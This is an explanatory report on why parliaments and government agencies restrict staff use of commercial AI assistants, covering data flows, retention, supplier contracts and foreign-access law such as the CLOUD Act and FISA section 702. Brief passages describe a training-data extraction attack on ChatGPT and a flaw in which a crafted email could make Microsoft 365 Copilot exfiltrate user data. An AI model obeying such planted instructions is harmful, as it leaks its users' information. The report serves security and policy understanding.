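# Why Legislatures and Government Agencies Restrict Internal Use of Commercial AI Assistants

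## AI assistants in government and who decides on their use

Legislatures and government agencies decide which AI assistants their own staff may use, for which tasks and with which information. These rules bind employees and, in a legislature, elected members, but not the companies or the general public. Most of them date from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many have changed since. In March 2024 the chief administrative officer of the United States House of Representatives had Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, blocked on all House Windows devices (Axios, *Scoop*, 2024). Eighteen months later the House made up to 6,000 one-year Copilot licences available to its offices (Axios, *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House*, 2025). By August 2026 roughly half of those licences were in use and House officials had extended the deal (Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer,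 *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, 2026).

The 2024 block covered what House officials called the commercial version of Copilot, while the version purchased in 2025 came with extra legal and data protections. Much of the apparent disorder in government rules on AI comes from such differences between products that share a brand name.

### What the products are

An AI assistant is a product that answers requests in ordinary language. Government rules repeatedly mention ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. The user writes a question or instruction, called a prompt, and often pastes in or attaches a document. The prompt usually travels over the internet to a data centre that the supplier owns or rents,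 where the model generates an answer, so an official who asks for a summary of a letter is sending that letter to another organisation. The supplier may keep a copy of both the prompt and the answer.

Consumer, business and government versions of AI assistants differ in their terms. Anyone can use a consumer version, whether free or individually paid, under the supplier's standard conditions. Institutions buy government versions on negotiated conditions, often in a separate cloud, with limits on how long the supplier keeps prompts and whether it may train future models with them. Business versions lie in between, and their suppliers usually promise not to train on the customer's data. In June 2023 the House allowed staff limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT and prohibited the free one. An institution's version can also behave differently from the consumer one. The Copilot that House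 staff use does not criticise parties or politicians, so press secretaries cannot use it for a fair amount of their work.

AI assistants also differ in what data they can access. A standalone chatbot works with what the user gives it, while an assistant built into office software can draw on the user's email, calendar and files without anyone pasting them in. Products with the same brand name can differ in this way. According to the notice described in FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate's Copilot Chat has no access to Senate data unless a user shares it in a prompt. The House licences, however, are for a Copilot that staff can connect to their email and stored documents. Because this assistant can reach material that the user never chose to send, the House relies more heavily on Microsoft's terms and on its own access settings.

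Built-in assistants also arrive without anyone choosing them. When the Committee on House Administration surveyed the House's software suppliers in 2023, it found AI features "already saturating operations". Suppliers were adding AI to programs that the House had approved years before, so staff could use it without visiting a chatbot's website. The committee concluded that purchasing was the practical place to keep track of AI and shifted its oversight there (Committee on House Administration, 2024).

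An agent can also open files, use other software and carry out several steps without a separate request for each. For example, it might sort a folder of letters from constituents, draft a reply to each and record the replies in a casework system, choosing the intermediate steps itself. A mistake in the sorting would then affect the replies and records before a person had checked any of the work. In practice, the boundary between agents and chatbots is blurred. One Republican congressional aide loaded years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account and had Claude build a database of the reporters he deals with, which updates automatically after each new conversation.

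Some institutions give their staff access to AI models through an in-house platform. In July 2026, the European Parliament was building one called the EPGenAI Hub, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (Collins, 2026) lists the models planned for it as ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet, Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small. The last three are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers.

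### Who holds the power to restrict

In a legislature, the decision usually starts with the administrators who run its computer systems. The House's chief administrative officer acted in 2024 on an assessment by the chamber's Office of Cybersecurity. In the Senate, that role belongs to the Sergeant at Arms, whose chief information officer announces which tools staff may use. The European Parliament's technical services switched off AI features on lawmakers' devices in February 2026 after recommendations from its cybersecurity and data protection teams, according to CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns*. A committee of members may oversee the administrators, as the Committee on House Administration does for the House's officers. By the end of 2024 the House had an AI policy, House Information Technology Policy 8, which defines permitted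 and prohibited uses, provides a procedure for proposing new ones and is due for review at least once a session.

A legislature differs from a ministry most in the independence of its members. Each member of Congress runs an office and employs its staff. The central office can keep a program off a House computer, but it has little say over how a senator wants speeches written. The chambers encourage each office to write its own AI policy, and a House office that wants Copilot is supposed to have one. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office lets staff use AI to streamline work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches, and it checks unannounced. A former senior House staffer described his own office's practice as "a free-for-all". Offices also spend their own money on AI. ChatGPT accounted for about nine of every ten dollars of House offices' visible AI spending in the year to the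 end of March 2026, according to a CNBC analysis reported in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026).

Authority over AI assistants is spread across several levels of the executive branch. A ministry or department can set rules for its own employees. A central digital or purchasing agency can write guidance or negotiate contracts for the whole government. A security agency can judge whether a service is safe for a given class of information. A president, prime minister or cabinet can issue an order that covers every department.

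The United States has an unusually explicit version of this arrangement. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Cybersecurity* describes how FISMA, the main information security statute, divides the work. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, gives agencies strategic support. The Department of Homeland Security gives operational support, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes standards, and each agency handles its day-to-day security. The *Handbook Other IT Authorities* explains that Homeland Security's binding operational directives are compulsory for executive departments and agencies. Nearly every commercial assistant is a cloud service, and agencies that use cloud services must also follow the security authorisation process of the FedRAMP programme. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* states that this requirement "may not be ignored".

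Other bodies also set rules that affect how agencies use AI. The General Services Administration, the central purchasing agency, issued a long-awaited contract clause on AI around the start of October 2026, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). The National Archives decides how the law on official records applies. A civil servant who wants to summarise a memo with an AI assistant may therefore be subject to half a dozen authorities, while a congressional aide with the same memo has to satisfy only the chamber's administrators and the elected member who employs them.

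### Why executive rules usually stop at the legislature's door

A security directive under FISMA that binds the Treasury has no force in a senator's office, because FISMA borrows its definition of "agency" from the United States Code's chapter on federal information policy. The text in the Social Security Administration's *Title 44 United States Code* defines an agency as a department, corporation or other establishment in the executive branch, or an independent regulatory agency. This leaves out the House and the Senate, and the definition expressly excludes the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive on behalf of Congress. Statutes define "agency" in various ways, as the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* discusses, so the wording of each one matters. This definition, for example, covers independent regulators even though they are comparatively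 free of presidential control.

The definition reflects the separation of powers. Congress investigates the executive, and *Congress / Legislative Affairs* notes that federal agencies' chief information officers may have to testify before it. If those agencies chose the software Congress uses to prepare its questions, or could inspect how staff used it, the executive would be overseeing Congress instead. In its collected flash reports, the Committee on House Administration (2024) cited the House's "unique legislative, security, and oversight responsibilities" as a reason AI poses distinct governance problems there. Parliaments in other countries generally protect their independence similarly, through parliamentary privilege or the right to run their own administration, though the details vary.

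Legislatures still borrow standards from the executive branch. The House committee directed the bodies under it to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk because it expected the framework to become the standard, although no law required them to follow it. The Senate's notice on Copilot Chat supported the product partly by noting that it runs in Microsoft's government cloud and meets federal security requirements. Legislatures have been less ready to follow executive agencies in publishing much of their AI governance. The Senate's AI policy is not public, and Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the criteria for approval. Much of the evidence about Congress therefore comes from leaked memos and interviews.

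### The five forms of restriction

Restrictions on assistants take five basic forms, which institutions often combine.

- A *block* makes a product or feature unavailable on official devices or networks. In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features, such as writing assistants, on the work devices of members and staff, as The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reported.
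- A *limit by type of data* permits the tool and restricts what users may enter. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* bars, among other things, medical records, immigration details and draft legislation that is not yet public.
- A *time-limited pilot* gives a set group access for a set period, usually in return for information about how they use it. The House's Copilot scheme began in this way, with one-year licences, and The Decoder's *US House starts pilot program with Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant* described it as a trial.
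- An *approved list* names the tools that staff may use, usually with the kinds of data each may receive. By March 2026 the Senate had cleared Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official Senate data, the higher of the two tiers in its risk framework.
- The *exclusion of a supplier* bars a company or its products by name, whatever the version and whatever the data. The Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic early in 2026 and the company sued, according to the conservative outlet behind RedState's *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff* (2026).

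A product's absence from an approved list is legally different from an exclusion order, though the two can look the same from outside. A product may be missing because nobody has finished reviewing it, and an administrator can add it with a memo. An exclusion order stands until someone withdraws it or a court sets it aside. Blocks are also often narrower and shorter-lived than the headlines suggest. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* described the Parliament's measure as temporary, and five months later the Parliament was preparing to offer its members several commercial models.

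An approved list can also be restrictive. The Senate's list lets staff use chatbots with official data, but in September 2026 Senate offices still had no authorisation to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI safety, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026).

### The reasons given, and the reasons that operate

Institutions give seven main reasons for these restrictions:

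- Information in a prompt may leave the institution's control, which was the House's stated ground in 2024.
- A foreign government may be able to reach the data through the supplier, a concern that CybersecAsia's *EU Parliament mandates disablement of AI features on devices of lawmakers* (2026) listed behind the European Parliament's decision.
- Prompts and answers may be official records that the law obliges a public body to keep, although the National Archives exempted use for "personal convenience" in guidance that Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reported.
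- Classified information may enter a system that has no authorisation to hold it.
- An agent may take a harmful step before anyone can stop it.
- The government may distrust the supplier itself, because of its ownership, its home country or its conduct.
- Officials and lawmakers must answer for their decisions in person, as the European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members in November 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*; she accepted that AI can help to draft amendments.

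The stated reason for a restriction may differ from the actual one. One way to check is to see whether the restriction fits the stated reason. The House's 2024 block on Copilot fits fairly well. If officials were worried about data reaching unapproved clouds, they should have been willing to consider a version designed to prevent that. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) reported that within a week of the block, the chief administrative officer had told staff of a plan to review the government version.

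Better data protection allowed the House to buy Copilot but does not explain why the House wanted it. When Speaker Mike Johnson announced the purchase, he cited savings and Congress's capacity to serve the public. People familiar with House operations told The Washington Post that another motive was to keep pace with an executive branch that was adopting AI quickly. The House committee's December 2024 report had already raised this concern publicly, warning that a technological lag would weaken oversight. Price may also have helped, since AI companies were then offering their services to the government for a dollar and the Speaker's office was discussing those terms.

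The Senate's list is harder to interpret. Claude was missing from it in March 2026, and RedState pointed out that, of the suppliers in question, only Anthropic was then suing the federal government. The timing weakly suggests a political motive. The House has cleared Claude for official work, while the Senate had still not done so in August 2026. An unfinished security review could also explain Claude's absence, and the Senate has not published the criteria that would show which explanation is correct.

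## How official information leaves through an assistant

In 2024, the House worried that its data could reach an unapproved cloud through Copilot. This can happen with a single document. Suppose a constituent writes to her representative about a refused disability benefit, giving her name, address and diagnosis. An aide pastes the letter into an AI assistant and asks for a summary and a draft reply.

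### The path of one letter

On the aide's device, what matters most is whether the account is personal or managed by the institution. A personal account usually saves the conversation in a history that also appears on the aide's own phone and home computer, and the aide keeps that history after leaving the job. If the institution manages the account, its administrators can close it, and they can run software that checks outgoing text and raises an alert.

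The letter then travels to a data centre. Encryption protects it on the way, but the supplier's servers have to decrypt it because the model works on readable text. Under consumer terms the supplier chooses where this happens. In January 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov, a government version designed to run inside an agency's own part of Microsoft's cloud. The letter stays on the institution's premises only if the institution runs an open-weight model on its own machines. The data centre's location and the supplier's nationality affect which governments could demand a copy.

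The service keeps a copy of the letter, partly so the aide can reopen the conversation and partly so the supplier can detect abuse, though the model does not learn from the letter while answering. In late 2025 OpenAI kept consumer chats until the user deleted them, then normally erased them within 30 days. Google kept consumer Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and for up to 72 hours even if the user had turned the history off. Institutional customers could often set their own retention period, subject to any legal duty to keep the prompts as records.

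A court can order an AI company to keep chats it had promised to delete. In May 2025 a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, a duty that lasted until late September. The order covered consumer accounts and ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller organisations, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. An office on the Team plan would have lost control over deletion even though it was paying for a business product.

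Human reviewers may also read what officials enter. Google warned consumer users of Gemini not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, and kept reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. OpenAI allowed authorised staff and contractors to read consumer chats for reasons such as investigating abuse. Terms for institutions narrow this access. Google promised customers of its paid office suite that nobody outside their organisation would review their Gemini prompts without permission.

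The last possible step is for the supplier to train a model on the conversation. *Computing* reported that European officials feared suppliers would use uploaded material to improve their models and so expose it outside its original context. If a supplier trains on the aide's conversation, the model's parameters change so that it becomes slightly more likely to produce similar text. A letter that appears once among billions of documents usually can't be recovered from the model, but a model can reproduce text word for word if it appears many times in the training data. Deleting the conversation afterwards does not undo the training.

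In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether training data could be recovered from ChatGPT. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages. They verified these against text from the public web, so the experiment shows that extraction is possible but isn't evidence that anyone has extracted an official's prompt.

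Consumer and institutional terms differ most clearly on training. In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all excluded institutional customers' prompts from training by default, but OpenAI could train on consumer chats unless the user opted out. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default before August 2025, when it began asking users to choose whether to allow it. It would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days if the user refused. An office that had picked the consumer version of Claude because of its earlier terms would have had to notice the change.

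### Why built-in assistants are harder to block

An institution can block a chatbot's website by its address, but a writing assistant inside a phone's keyboard or an email program may have no separate address. It can send text over the same connection the program uses for ordinary work, so blocking that connection could also disable email. Administrators then depend on the manufacturer for an off switch, and they have to check for new features and changed settings after each update.

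Users may also not realise that anything has left the device. An aide who pastes a letter into ChatGPT knows that another company's product is involved, but someone who taps a "summarise" button above an email may assume, sometimes correctly, that the phone produces the summary itself. When Apple introduced its writing tools in late 2024, they handled some requests on the phone, sent more demanding ones to Apple's servers and, with the user's consent, passed others to ChatGPT.

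### The European Parliament's decision of February 2026

In February 2026, the European Parliament switched off writing assistants, virtual assistants and tools that summarise text or web pages on users' devices. Its technical support desk told users that some features sent data to the cloud for "tasks that could be handled locally", according to messages that Politico saw and Computing quoted. The IT department could not guarantee where the data would end up. It was still working out how much the features shared with suppliers, and thought it "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew.

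Accounts differ on which devices lost these features. CADE mentions only tablets, The Next Web mentions tablets and smartphones, and Computing lists laptops as well. The Parliament declined for security reasons to name the manufacturers or operating systems, so outsiders cannot tell which products its experts were unable to clear.

Email and calendars worked as before, and Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* describes third-party apps as mostly unaffected. As far as the reports show, a member who lost the summary button in a tablet's browser could still open a chatbot app. The Parliament dealt with the rest through advice, telling members to check the AI settings on their personal phones, keep work emails and documents away from tools that "scan or analyze content", and be careful with apps that ask for broad access to data.

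No leak appears to have prompted the decision. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, calls the measure precautionary and records no actual harm. The IT department intended to keep the features off until it had established what data they shared and whether the devices could do the work themselves. The features may still be off, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, and Kitson both mentioned the switch-off in November 2026 without reporting a reversal.

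Staff kept using AI after the switch-off. Stanciuc reported that by July 2026 about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, used it every day. The Parliament was then testing its EPGenAI Hub and hoped to begin the rollout as early as September. According to dev.ua's *The European Parliament is launching its own AI platform*, the Hub's three open-weight models run on the Parliament's infrastructure, while ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet run in outside clouds. Whether a constituent's letter pasted into the Hub left the Parliament would therefore depend on which model the user picked.

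The reports from November describe the Hub as a place for sensitive work. The three locally run models fit that description, but the other two fit it only if the Parliament has obtained strict terms from whoever hosts them. Under the planned rule for other tools, members and staff may keep using commercial products for less sensitive tasks but must not put sensitive files into a public one.

### A commercial model in the Parliament's archives

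The Parliament had already chosen a commercial model for another purpose. In October 2024 it opened an assistant, usually called Archibot, that answers the public's questions about its historical archives. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* puts the collection at 2.1 million official documents and says the Parliament reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. In *An AI tool is making the European Parliament's history easier to understand*, Davies (2024) quotes Ludovic Delepine, the head of the archives unit, as wanting no data "that could be collected or extracted for other purposes".

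*Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delepine, 2025) describes how archival documents reach a model. Archivists process a whole collection and upload it. Software cuts each document into overlapping pieces of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each piece into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, one search finds the 10 best matches by keyword and another finds the 20 best by meaning. The system reranks these 30 and passes at most eight to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

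The archivists decide in advance what the model can receive from the collection. The material is also public, since the European Parliament offers its archival documents from 1952 to 1984 to any citizen through the same dashboard. By contrast, the summary button on a member's tablet worked on whatever was on the screen, which might be a confidential draft, and sent an unknown amount of it to a supplier.

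This comparison suggests that the Parliament objected to the data flow rather than to commercial models as such. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained internal documents about the archive project, and its *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) found that the Parliament had carried out neither a risk assessment nor a data protection impact assessment, the formal study that EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. The Parliament had no direct contract for the service and relied on the European Commission's agreement with Amazon. ICCL concluded that Amazon, not the Parliament, was in control.

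ICCL's criticism is strong on accountability and accuracy. In the Parliament's own test, Claude had wrongly answered a simple question about the first president of the European Commission. The criticism is weaker on confidentiality, because Amazon promises in its Bedrock documentation that the companies behind the models do not receive customers' prompts. The missing contract with Anthropic therefore matters less than it seems. Leaking documents that are already public would also do little harm, although users' questions could reveal something about the people asking. The Parliament seems to have tolerated incomplete checks for public documents but not for documents that might be confidential.

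Other EU bodies also distinguish tools by who controls them. The European Commission's 2023 *Guidelines for staff on the use of online available generative artificial intelligence* cover third-party tools on the public internet and leave tools that the Commission develops or controls to a separate assessment. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), lets its staff use the Commission's assistant, GPT@EC, in all their activities, including investigations and audits. Its own guidelines and a service agreement with the Commission govern that use.

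### Two uploads to ChatGPT

In Australia, the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority disclosed in October 2025 that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT that March without authorisation. The file had more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants to a programme that helps flood victims in the Northern Rivers region sell, raise or strengthen their homes. It contained names, addresses, phone numbers and some health information. The authority estimated that the breach might affect up to 3,000 people.

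The authority had found no evidence that anyone had made the information public. The known consequences were an investigation, internet monitoring for the data, and a warning to flood victims more than six months after the upload. The delay itself harmed the victims because they could not take precautions in the meantime.

The second upload was by Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises others on security. Politico reported in January 2026 that he had put contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. None was classified, but some were marked "for official use only". Most employees of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, could not open ChatGPT at the time, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception.

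CISA's automated monitoring flagged the uploads. Senior department officials reviewed whether they had done any damage, but Politico could not learn what the officials concluded. CISA said its director had used ChatGPT with permission, for a short time and with departmental controls in place. Those controls produced alerts but did not stop the documents from reaching OpenAI.

### Exposure, disclosure and what a contract can change

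In both cases a supplier received information it should not have had, but there is no public evidence that the information went any further. The word "leak" can mean exposure to a supplier, where one more organisation holds a copy, or disclosure, where an outsider can read it. Using the same word for both makes an upload sound like publication.

Information given to an assistant can still be disclosed, usually by more ordinary routes than training. In March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In mid-2025 search engines listed thousands of chats whose users had created public links to them, many apparently without understanding what the setting did. Litigation can also force disclosure, as when a US court ordered OpenAI to give the New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed, an order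 that a second judge upheld in January 2026. All of these disclosures depended on stored copies, so deleting chats quickly protects against more of them than banning their use in training does.

A negotiated contract can remove most of the risk from training, shorten retention and limit who may read prompts. It can also require the supplier to report breaches, which consumer terms may not do in a way that is useful to an institution. But the customer can rarely watch the supplier delete data, and relies instead on audits, certification and the threat of taking its business elsewhere. A contract also cannot prevent software faults. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that could have let a specially written email make the assistant send out a user's data without the user clicking anything. The flaw affected the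 product that institutions buy, and the product's terms on training offered no protection against it. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by the flaw.

The strongest argument for signing such contracts is that many institutions already store their email and files with the same companies. If the constituent's letter arrived in a mailbox on Microsoft's servers, using Copilot within the same protected cloud exposes it to no new supplier. But it may expose the letter to more colleagues, because office assistants search everything a user has permission to open, which makes a folder that an administrator shared too widely years ago much easier to find. The institution has to correct those permissions itself.

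Contract terms also protect only the prompts that staff send through the contracted account. A government version of ChatGPT would have covered the New South Wales spreadsheet only if the contractor had used it. Institutions can encourage contractors to use an approved tool by giving them access to one, as well as employees, and can block or monitor other tools. CISA's monitoring detected the uploads, but only after the documents had left the agency.

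## Foreign law and the location of data

The European Parliament's technical staff could not say where text from members' devices ended up. Knowing the location would have solved only part of the problem, because a foreign court or intelligence agency can also obtain data through the company that holds it.

Data residency means storing and processing data inside a stated territory. Data sovereignty means controlling data so that no foreign government can lawfully compel access to it. A supplier can offer residency by using a data centre in the right country, but sovereignty depends on who owns the supplier, where it does business and which of its staff can open the files.

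Several countries claim access to data held abroad. *Rapport n° 199* (Richard, 2025), a French Senate committee report, lists American and Indian statutes and the Chinese intelligence law that is also cited in arguments for banning DeepSeek. European debate focuses on the United States because American companies hold so much European data. In a May 2026 hearing, Philippe Latombe, who chaired a French National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence, said Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70% of the European cloud market (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

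### What the CLOUD Act allows

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that a company served with such a warrant must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is.

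The Act applies to companies that offer electronic communication or remote computing services to the public, and a cloud-based AI assistant seems to count as a remote computing service. The company must also be subject to American jurisdiction, which can include companies based elsewhere (Global Data Review, 2019). A European supplier with an office or substantial business in the United States may therefore be subject to the Act.

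Congress left "possession, custody, or control" undefined, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. A company that runs the servers clearly has possession, but control is harder to judge. In other kinds of cases, American courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents, and some have asked whether it could obtain them in practice. An American parent would probably have control under either test if it owns its European subsidiary outright and its engineers can log in to the subsidiary's systems. A company that only licenses software to an independent European operator, and cannot log in to the operator's systems, probably would not.

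To get the content of messages under the Act, prosecutors must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a specific crime. The industry group BSA stresses in its explainer that the supplier can then ask the court to change or cancel the order.

The Act also created a special objection for conflicts with foreign law. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2703*, the supplier has 14 days to file it. The court then weighs American against foreign interests, the penalties the supplier might face, the customer's ties to each country and whether investigators could get the information in a less harmful way. While the court considers the objection, the supplier must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand it over. The supplier can use this objection only if the foreign law is that of a country with a qualifying agreement with the United States.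 At the end of 2025 the United Kingdom and Australia had such agreements in force and the European Union did not. A supplier caught between American and EU law could still appeal to comity, the general principle that courts take other countries' laws into account, but the outcome would be less certain.

The European Union has adopted a similar power. Microsoft's representative told the French inquiry that a 2023 EU regulation lets a member state's authorities order a cloud supplier to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored. European governments have therefore accepted that such a power can cross borders, and European objections to the CLOUD Act are mostly about who exercises it.

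### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect communications without a court order for each target. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. A special court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves and direct communications companies to assist.

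Section 702 targets must be non-Americans whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad, and the purpose must be to gather foreign intelligence. A minister's adviser in Paris or Berlin could easily qualify. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An April 2024 law also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, called it "a dizzying range" in testimony to Congress.

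Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because the court reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March and the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. Companies can still challenge a directive before the court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders. Collection must stop on 17 March 2027 unless something changes, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates demanded major reforms first. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

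Neither outcome would give a European ministry much more protection. The main reform under discussion would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, but it would not add protection for foreigners. If Congress lets the programme end, the agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. FISA defines foreign powers to include foreign governments and their components, so a court could still authorise surveillance of a ministry.

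### One prompt in a European data centre

Suppose an official in a European trade ministry asks an AI assistant to shorten a note on how far the ministry would compromise in talks with the United States. The ministry's contract is with the Irish subsidiary of an American company. The prompt goes to a data centre in Frankfurt, where the model writes the summary, and the supplier keeps the prompt and the summary for 30 days. The data never leaves the European Union, as the supplier promised.

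The CLOUD Act would be little use to an American who wanted the negotiating position, because a negotiating position is not normally evidence of a crime. If prosecutors suspected the official of taking bribes from an American exporter, they might get a warrant for the same note and serve it on the parent company, which would have to produce the note if it controlled the subsidiary's data. European law might forbid the disclosure, so the company might have to break one law to obey the other. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.

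An intelligence agency has a more obvious interest in the note. While section 702 orders remain in force, it could target the official's email address and direct the company to supply the associated communications. No judge would review that choice beforehand, and the ministry would probably never hear of it. There has been little public testing of whether a prompt to an AI assistant counts as a communication for this purpose, but a ministry would be unwise to assume that it does not.

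If the ministry held its own encryption keys, it could stop the supplier from reading a stored archive, but the supplier would still have to decrypt prompts for the model to process them. Deleting prompts immediately would leave less data to hand over if a demand came later, though an order could still cover future prompts. If the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own servers, no American company would have a copy of the prompts to hand over.

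### The Commission's use of Microsoft 365

In its 2020 Schrems II judgment, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because of American surveillance law. In May 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, the office suite in which Copilot now operates. The investigation tested how far a contract can deal with these problems.

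The EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) reported the investigation's finding that the Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission had not worked out which data went to which recipients in which countries. It had also failed to ensure that, for data processed in Europe, only European law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a demand to disclose that data.

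The supervisor reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December 2024 to fix these faults. The Commission had to:

- suspend data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries outside Europe that the EU had not recognised as protecting personal data adequately;
- map the remaining transfers, with their recipients, purposes and safeguards;
- specify in the contract what data Microsoft could collect and why, and make Microsoft act only on documented instructions;
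- ensure that Microsoft disclosed data processed in Europe only if EU or national law required it, and data processed elsewhere only under laws offering equivalent protection.

The suspension order was not aimed at transfers to the United States, because in July 2023 the EU had recognised American protection as adequate for companies that join a certification scheme. Latombe separately challenged that recognition. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025, and he appealed.

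Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* reported that the Commission and Microsoft both contested the supervisor's decision in court. They also changed the contract and the service, and on 11 July 2025 the head of the supervisory body closed the case. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, concluded that the Commission now controlled what happened to its data. Its contract specified the data, the purposes and the countries to which data could go. Microsoft had finished its EU Data Boundary, a programme for keeping customers' data in Europe, and had shown that transfers to countries without recognised protection were small and occasional. The Commission could justify the remaining transfers by important reasons of public interest.

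Wiewiórowski accepted that the new terms allowed Microsoft to hand over data processed in Europe only if European law required it. But a contract between the Commission and Microsoft cannot cancel an American court's power over Microsoft's parent company. It can require the company to notify the customer where possible, contest a disclosure order, and answer for any breach. The case therefore shows that an EU institution can lawfully use an American cloud service, but it is much weaker evidence that the data is beyond the reach of American law.

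### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025, a month before the supervisor closed the case, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. Senators asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body that supplies schools, town halls and other public services. Carniaux said he could not guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass this data to the American government without the French authorities' consent.

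Carniaux also said it had never happened. heise's *Not sovereign* reported his explanation that Microsoft checks every request and can refuse legally unfounded ones, but must comply with valid ones. Microsoft would want to tell the customer, but would first have to ask the American authorities for permission.

This testimony and the supervisor's decision a few weeks later are easier to reconcile than PPC Land suggested when it described a "striking disconnect" between them. Carniaux was answering a question about what could ever happen, while the supervisor had to judge whether the Commission had met its legal duties. The supervisor's letter is reassuring for a ministry that wants to comply with data protection law, but Carniaux's answer matters more if the ministry needs certainty about a particular file.

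Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the National Assembly inquiry under oath in May 2026 that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. It had also promised in its contracts to contest every request in court. Carniaux had left the company by then, and de Bilbao denied that his departure was connected to his testimony.

### Assistants that governments control

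Governments that find these assurances insufficient can run an assistant themselves or buy one from a domestic supplier. How well this protects their data depends on who controls the interface, the model and the servers. A government that builds its own interface can decide who logs in and what the system records, but it may still send every prompt to an American company's cloud.

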